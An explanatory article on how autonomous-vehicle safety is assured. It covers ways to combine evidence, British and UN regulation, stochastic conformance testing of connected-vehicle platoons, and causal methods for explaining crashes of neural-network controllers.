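Several pieces of evidence may look stronger together than they are. Suppose three methods each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a particular fault. If they miss it independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all three rely on the same false assumption, such as that nobody ever runs onto a crossing, and that this assumption hides the fault from all of them. Each method can still have a one-in-ten miss rate, but all three now miss the fault about one time in 20, fifty times as often as if they were independent.

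A developer can answer this without assuming that the methods are independent. The chance that at least one of several claims is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false. In the crossing example, suppose the developer has a 1 per cent doubt about the model behind the proof, a 3 per cent doubt about the claimed detection rate and a 2 per cent doubt about the monitor. If the safety argument depends on all three claims, the total doubt from them is at most 6 per cent, however closely the claims are connected.

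This makes the combination legitimate, but it gives a much less favourable number than multiplication does, and the whole argument can be weaker than its weakest part. To justify a better number, the developer has to show that two methods check the same claim and would go wrong for different reasons. Simulated images and recordings from real streets might meet that condition for the detector, provided that the simulator was not built from the same recordings.

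Mousavi and colleagues promise "holistic" verdicts from their framework but give no rule for calculating how strong the combined evidence is. The shared semantics could still help an assessor see that the proof and the simulation depend on the same assumption about pedestrians, provided both state it in the same terms. An assumption that nobody has written down stays hidden, as when the engineers forgot to state that the warehouse walls don't move.

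### What 195 studies had measured

Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2023) looked for evidence of how well methods like these work in practice in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a systematic review, which follows a fixed procedure for finding and selecting research. They used 26 papers chosen by experts to design a search, then refined it with the help of earlier reviews, 50 academics and 15 people from industry. Three academic search engines returned 10,735 studies. They kept the 195 that met their criteria, which required peer-reviewed work on the qualities of a whole system.

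Researchers most often stated requirements in temporal logics, which can express rules about order and time such as "once a person is on the crossing, the car stays still until the crossing is clear". They mostly used state machines and similar models to describe how a system behaves. In these models, the system moves between distinct states. Some models also included probabilities or continuous movement. The most common tools were the model checkers Prism and Uppaal, the robot simulator Gazebo, and the engineering package Matlab/Simulink.

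The 195 papers were much weaker on measurement than on mathematics. Many had no rigorous measure of how efficient, effective or thorough their method was. Most of those that did used general-purpose figures, such as the number of failures found, the time verification took or the number of states in the model. A regulator can't tell whether a car is safer from the fact that a model checker explored ten million states in an hour. The reviewers found a trend towards measures designed for particular kinds of system, but none were widely accepted, and there were no established benchmarks for comparing methods.

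The review found "very limited evidence of industrial applicability". This may be partly because it covered only peer-reviewed papers, and carmakers have little reason to publish their internal testing. Even so, the published research gave little evidence that a manufacturer could adopt these methods at full scale, and even less that it could adopt several of them together.

### Security, updates and evidence for users

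In the 2020 interview, Mousavi said that safety and security used to be separate fields of research, but that a car's safety case now has to include reasoning about security as well as correct driving. Attackers had already used entertainment systems to reach the steering and brakes. For the car at the crossing, the proof assumes that the brake command comes from the decision rules. An attacker who can send that command through the radio makes this assumption false without changing the rules, the detector or the monitor.

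Mousavi also wanted assurance to keep up with software updates, which create a similar problem. If the developer retrains the detector, the proof about braking may remain valid, but the 3,000 simulated approaches tested only the old version. A safety case that records which evidence depends on which component would show what to repeat. Mousavi told Riley that people's behaviour also changes once they are used to a robot, and that the Node would model this and use the models in verification. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may step out later, and a simulator based on their earlier behaviour would not include that.

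He also thought users could trust a manufacturer only if it made its intentions clear, had the car explain its decisions, and provided evidence of testing "that you can actually check yourself". He gave car advertisements as an example of poor transparency, because emissions measured in real conditions can differ drastically from the manufacturer's claims. He also wanted manufacturers to be open about the ethical principles behind a car's decisions. He said some of these principles should be agreed in common, perhaps in law, and asked whether a car imported from a country with different norms would need reprogramming.

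Few buyers could check an Isabelle proof, so this probably means evidence that an independent expert can check for them. Gary Burnett, a professor of transport human factors who was on the same programme's panel, said the aim should be trust that matches how reliable the technology is. People who distrust a new technology often become completely confident in it after a good experience, as many did with satellite navigation. A clear account of where the car has not been tested may therefore protect its passengers better than a reassuring summary of its tests.

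### What British law asks of developers

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows Britain's Secretary of State for Transport to authorise a vehicle that satisfies a "self-driving test", but in late 2026 the government cannot yet use this power. To satisfy the test, a vehicle must be capable of travelling safely and legally without anyone monitoring it with a view to intervening. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The judgement depends on place and circumstances, so a car might pass the test for motorways but not for city streets.

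The Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when assessing safety, and cannot authorise any automated vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 and, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, accepted comments until 9 September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government planned to seek parliamentary approval in 2027.

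The consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) holds automated vehicles to the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably, taking care around vulnerable road users and staying within the limits of the car's design. They describe behaviour and set no crash rate. The government considered a numerical target but decided that British trials would be too small in the short to medium term to show whether a car had met it. It expects evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads instead. The principles avoid this statistical problem, but they are vague and hard to turn into a specification.

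Under one principle, comparisons with human drivers should use comparable places and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which would limit the use of American crash records. Waymo compares its cars with the ordinary mix of American drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a large reduction in crashes against that benchmark would not by itself meet the British standard.

The demand for a safety case comes from a separate set of international rules, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, an audited choice of test methods, and a system for managing safety and reporting on cars in service. According to an official record of the March session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs,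 the draft relied more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests. Britain plans to apply the rules when it approves vehicle types. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, but the British consultation, written before the vote, gave early 2027.

Security, explainability and software updates are not among the ten principles, because the government intends to cover them elsewhere in the regulations. For updates, the Act gives an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the company behind the car, general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car no longer passes or commits a traffic infraction. The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation, and its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027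 as the target for the remaining legislation. Until that legislation is in place, a developer who retrains a pedestrian detector cannot know how much of the evidence British regulators will want again.

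## Testing connected vehicles whose behaviour varies, 2025 to 2026

The conformance tests that Mousavi helped to develop up to 2018 rely on a system responding to the same input in the same way every time. A platoon, a convoy of vehicles that keep their distance by exchanging messages, does not always do so. Each car broadcasts its position and acceleration by radio, and a busy channel delays or loses some messages. If the lead car brakes identically in two test runs, the third car may receive the message at once in the first run and half a second late in the second. A tester who compares one run of the platoon with one run of its model can't tell whether a difference comes from a fault or from delayed or lost messages.

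In 2025 Hugo Araujo and Mousavi at King's and Shiva Nejati at the University of Ottawa proposed comparing one set of many runs with another. They call the resulting relation stochastic conformance.

### Comparing distributions at each moment

The tester repeats the same test on both the model and the system, 50 times each in the published procedure. At any moment t, the 50 recorded accelerations give a distribution, y₁(t) for the model and y₂(t) for the system.The two outputs are stochastically close if they meet the conditions of (τ, ε)-closeness with distributions in place of single values. Every y₁(t) needs a match y₂(s) with |t − s| ≤ τ and d(y₁(t), y₂(s)) ≤ ε, where d is a distance between distributions, and every y₂(t) needs a match in y₁ in the same way. The systems conform if this is true for every input. (The paper's pseudocode doesn't match the definition. As printed, it passes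 a system as soon as a single moment finds a match. The software behind the experiment must have worked differently, because a test like that would hardly ever fail anything.)

For d the paper uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

d(f, g) = ½ ∫ (√f(x) − √g(x))² dx

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Strictly, this is the squared Hellinger distance, and the usual definition takes its square root.

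For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−Δ²/8σ²). For example, if a follower's acceleration varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s² and its average is 0.5 m/s² away from the model's, the distance is about 0.39 and the follower passes at ε = 0.5. If the averages are 0.75 m/s² apart, the distance is about 0.68 and it fails. With the square root, the first distance would be 0.63 and that follower would fail too, so the published threshold is valid only with the published formula.

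### Why one distance for the whole run isn't enough

The main existing alternative came from Qin, Hashemi and colleagues at the University of Southern California. Their 2023 paper, *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduces each pair of runs to one number, in the simplest case the total gap between the two trajectories over the whole run. The systems conform if that number stays below a limit λ with probability at least 1 − δ. For their comparison, Araujo and colleagues set λ to 2.5 and δ to 0.25, so at least three quarters of the pairs must stay below the limit.

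A total of this kind can stay low despite a short, violent fault. If a follower brakes 6 m/s² too hard for 0.3 seconds and is otherwise perfect, the total is only 1.8 and the follower passes. The total can also grow large because of a short delay. If a follower does everything correctly but half a second late, each 2 m/s² change in the required acceleration adds 1 to the total, and the follower fails after three such changes. With τ = 1 s and the same small variation between runs as before, stochastic conformance would fail the first follower and pass the second.

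Comparing the distribution of runs at each moment separately can miss faults in how a single run changes over time, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss. For example, a model might have the follower hold a gentle acceleration for ten seconds in half the runs and a gentle deceleration in the other half. A faulty follower that switches between the two every second, and is equally likely to start with either, has the same distribution at every moment. It therefore conforms perfectly, even though it would be very uncomfortable to ride in.

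### The platoon experiment

Araujo and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated platoon of five cars on a straight road. A human drives the first car, and the others follow automatically. The test input is the first car's acceleration, and the output is the acceleration of the cars behind it. The researchers inserted 100 faults into the model's code, including added delays, noise, dropped messages and swapped logical or arithmetic operators. Judging by the results, 90 of these should have failed the test, and the other ten should have passed because they stayed within the allowed margins.

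They generated the lead car's behaviour at random, by simulated annealing and by a genetic algorithm. The last two methods used the objectives of closeness to violation, coverage and diversity from Mousavi's 2019 work.

| Test generation | Method | Faults detected | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Stochastic conformance | 71 | 19 | 0 |
| Random | Qin and colleagues | 70 | 20 | 5 |
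| Simulated annealing | Stochastic conformance | 81 | 9 | 0 |
| Simulated annealing | Qin and colleagues | 77 | 23 as printed, probably 13 | 6 |
| Genetic algorithm | Stochastic conformance | 85 | 5 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | Qin and colleagues | 79 | 11 | 4 |

The printed baseline row for simulated annealing adds up to 110 tests instead of 100. The paper highlights a fall in missed faults from 23 in this baseline to 8 in a variant with a different distance measure. If there were 90 real faults, as in the other rows, the baseline missed 13, so the real fall was probably from 13 to 8.

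Most of these results fit the argument for the new method. Of the six extra faults it found with the genetic algorithm, four were noise faults, which tend to produce short bursts of deviation. The baseline's false alarms came mostly from small delays. Changing λ alone would not have let the baseline match the new method. A lower limit might catch more faults but could not remove any of the four false alarms, and a higher limit could not add to the 79 detections.

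Still, the lead in detection is small, only one fault with random tests. Switching from random tests to the genetic algorithm helped much more than changing the oracle, exposing 14 extra faults. The researchers call the difference significant but give no statistical test. The false-alarm result is based on only ten harmless variants. If those were a random sample, zero alarms in ten would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 26 per cent.

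The second half of the experiment gives clearer evidence on spikes. The researchers altered the correct model's output by adding three kinds of faulty signal that an existing catalogue lists as common in cyber-physical systems. Stochastic conformance detected 82 of 90 spikes, and the baseline detected 65. Both methods detected 88 oscillations. Stochastic conformance detected 60 overshoots, in which the signal goes past its target before settling, and the baseline detected 56. Both methods therefore missed about a third or more of the overshoots, and in a convoy an overshoot can close the gap to the car in front.

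### What a tolerance of 0.5 allows

Araujo and colleagues kept the tolerances of one second and 0.5 m/s² from an earlier platoon study by domain experts. But the Hellinger distance has no unit, so an ε of 0.5 no longer means 0.5 m/s². It allows the average acceleration to be wrong by about 2.35 standard deviations. The test is therefore more lenient for a noisier platoon, which is odd for a safety check. It allows an error of 0.24 m/s² if the followers' acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² between runs, and 2.35 m/s² if the standard deviation is 1 m/s².

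The Wasserstein metric, one of the alternatives they tried, would have kept the unit. It measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other, so for two distributions of the same shape, a tolerance of 0.5 means what the experts intended. With this metric, the genetic algorithm found 82 code faults instead of 85, and only 71 spikes. An engineer might reasonably accept that loss for a tolerance that somebody can justify in a safety case.

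A more serious problem is that the test can miss rare, severe failures. For example, a follower that should hold its speed, with the same variation of 0.25 m/s² as before, might do so in 45 runs out of 50 and brake at 6 m/s² for no reason in the other five. The normal curve that the experiment fits to the 50 values would then have a mean of −0.6 m/s² and a standard deviation of about 1.8. Its distance from the model would be 0.49, and the follower would pass. The baseline would be no stricter, since a δ of 0.25 lets a quarter of the runs go wrong. If the follower braked like this in only one run in 100, there would be a 60 per cent chance that it wouldn't happen in any of the 50 runs.

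A smaller ε would catch the first of these followers but cause more false alarms. A separate limit on how often a follower may brake hard would also catch it. Without a change like these, a pass is evidence that the platoon's usual behaviour matches the model's, but a safety case for a convoy depends mainly on the unusual behaviour.

Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of margins affects the results, that the normal curve is an assumption based on their data, and that one case study can't represent cyber-physical systems in general.

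### What a learned controller would add

The followers in this platoon use the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how quickly that gap is closing, so the experiment tested no learned component. As with the earlier conformance tests, the same software would still produce a verdict if a neural network replaced the formula.

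The researchers started the experiment with a correct platoon and introduced faults into copies of it, so they knew their reference was correct. A network that drives through a town is harder to test this way because nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

Sometimes an older controller can serve as the reference. Engineers have been replacing model predictive control, which is precise but needs a lot of computing, with neural networks for tasks such as lane keeping. A conformance test can show whether the network behaves like the controller it replaces. But the test counts every large difference as a fault, so a network that starts braking a few seconds earlier than the old controller fails, even when braking earlier is safer.

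Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest building the reference at the level of objects in a scene. Their research agenda concerns vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models to interpret their surroundings. They want such a system to turn its sensor data into an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations, so that engineers can state requirements in those terms and test against them. Language models could help to draft the requirements from existing documents, but the researchers want independent checks on every draft, including checks that it is consistent and fits the system's observed behaviour. This would make the missing specification easier to write and check. Someone would still have to decide what the car should do, and the researchers accept that the scene description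 can be wrong.

The statistical method would also be harder to apply to a learned component. The platoon's test input is one number that changes over time. A controller that works from camera images would also respond to light, weather and the colour of the lorry ahead, so a pass in one set of conditions might be weak evidence for a pass in another. Its errors may also be all or nothing. A detector that reports an obstacle in five runs out of 50 produces the two-humped mixture of cruising and hard braking, which a normal curve describes badly and the published threshold accepts.

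### Finding out what caused a crash

A failed conformance test produces a recording of the failure but no explanation for it. Mousavi has also worked on explaining these failures, with Araujo, Hana Chockler of King's and others. Their 2025 work uses actual causality, a mathematical theory of what caused a particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that type. The method divides the recording into time slices, replaces slices of chosen variables with alternatives, and checks whether the failure disappears.

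They applied it to an earlier version of the platoon, in which one follower hit another and, with different message settings, the last car fell out of radio range. The researchers traced both failures to the lead car's sharp acceleration followed by braking. This manoeuvre triggered so many messages that the channel became congested and the followers stopped receiving information in time. A smoother manoeuvre between 20 and 30 seconds prevented both failures. The researchers then changed the model to limit acceleration whenever too many messages were being lost.

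This is more useful to an engineer than a verdict alone, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge, because the user has to choose which variables might be causes and supply equations for how they affect one another. Nobody can write useful equations of this kind for the inside of a large neural network. The platoon again used the Intelligent Driver Model, so the assessment that Mousavi's 2025 experiments did not test learned driving still stands.

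Colleagues at King's have since applied the theory to a learned controller. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) treat the controller as a black box and change only its surroundings. Khen Elimelech, who leads the university's Autonomous Robots Lab, wrote the paper with Chockler and three others. Mousavi is not an author, but the paper cites his work with Chockler.

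A neural network steers their car along a simulated track with obstacles, using readings from a laser scanner. When the car crashes, the method looks for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash, meaning a collision with the same obstacle, when all the others are removed. Without that condition, removing an obstacle might make the car hit a different one, and the method would then explain the wrong crash. For a similar reason, it considers only obstacles that the car had observed before the crash.

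Trying every combination of obstacles reliably finds the smallest set that causes the crash, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional obstacle. The faster method first removes obstacles at random, typically in 100 to 300 simulated runs, and records which removals change the outcome. An obstacle scores highly if removing it, alone or with few others, prevents the original crash. The method then adds obstacles to an empty track, highest score first, until the crash recurs. An optional last step tries every combination within that set to check whether a smaller one also causes the crash.

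The researchers tested this on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The table gives the median results for 15 obstacles.

| Method | Simulation runs | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,152 | 3 |
| Guided, with the last step (200 random runs) | 399 | 3 |
| Guided, without the last step (100 random runs) | 109 | 9.5 |

The guided search found an equally short explanation with about a third of the computing. It could cut the computing by about nine tenths, but then the explanation included most of the obstacles on the track. The saving also depends on the settings. With only 100 random runs, the full guided method needed 1,261 simulations, more than trying everything, and with six obstacles trying everything always took the least computing. The "orders of magnitude" saving reported in King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise*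 (2026) is right only if the initial random runs are not counted.

Two follow-up papers from October 2026 address limits of this first version. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) show that knowing which obstacles are enough to cause a crash doesn't tell an engineer how to prevent it. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together reproduce the crash, but so do 1, 5 and 6. The crash therefore still happens if only obstacle 3 is removed, but removing 1 and 3 together prevents it. Their new method searches directly for removals that prevent the crash. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) allow obstacles to move as well as disappear. An obstacle counts as more responsible if moving it half a metre to the left would have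 prevented the crash than if it would have had to move ten metres. They found that this guided the search better in two driving simulators with neural controllers.

All three papers explain a crash in terms of the car's surroundings. An engineer learns that these three obstacles, in these positions, make the network crash the car, and gets a much simpler scene in which to study the failure. The papers don't explain why the network steered into the obstacles. The method also replays the crash many times, changing only the surroundings, and the researchers assume that nothing else varies. In a platoon with an unreliable radio, the same obstacles could produce a crash in one run and none in the next, so each of those several hundred simulations would have to be run repeatedly.
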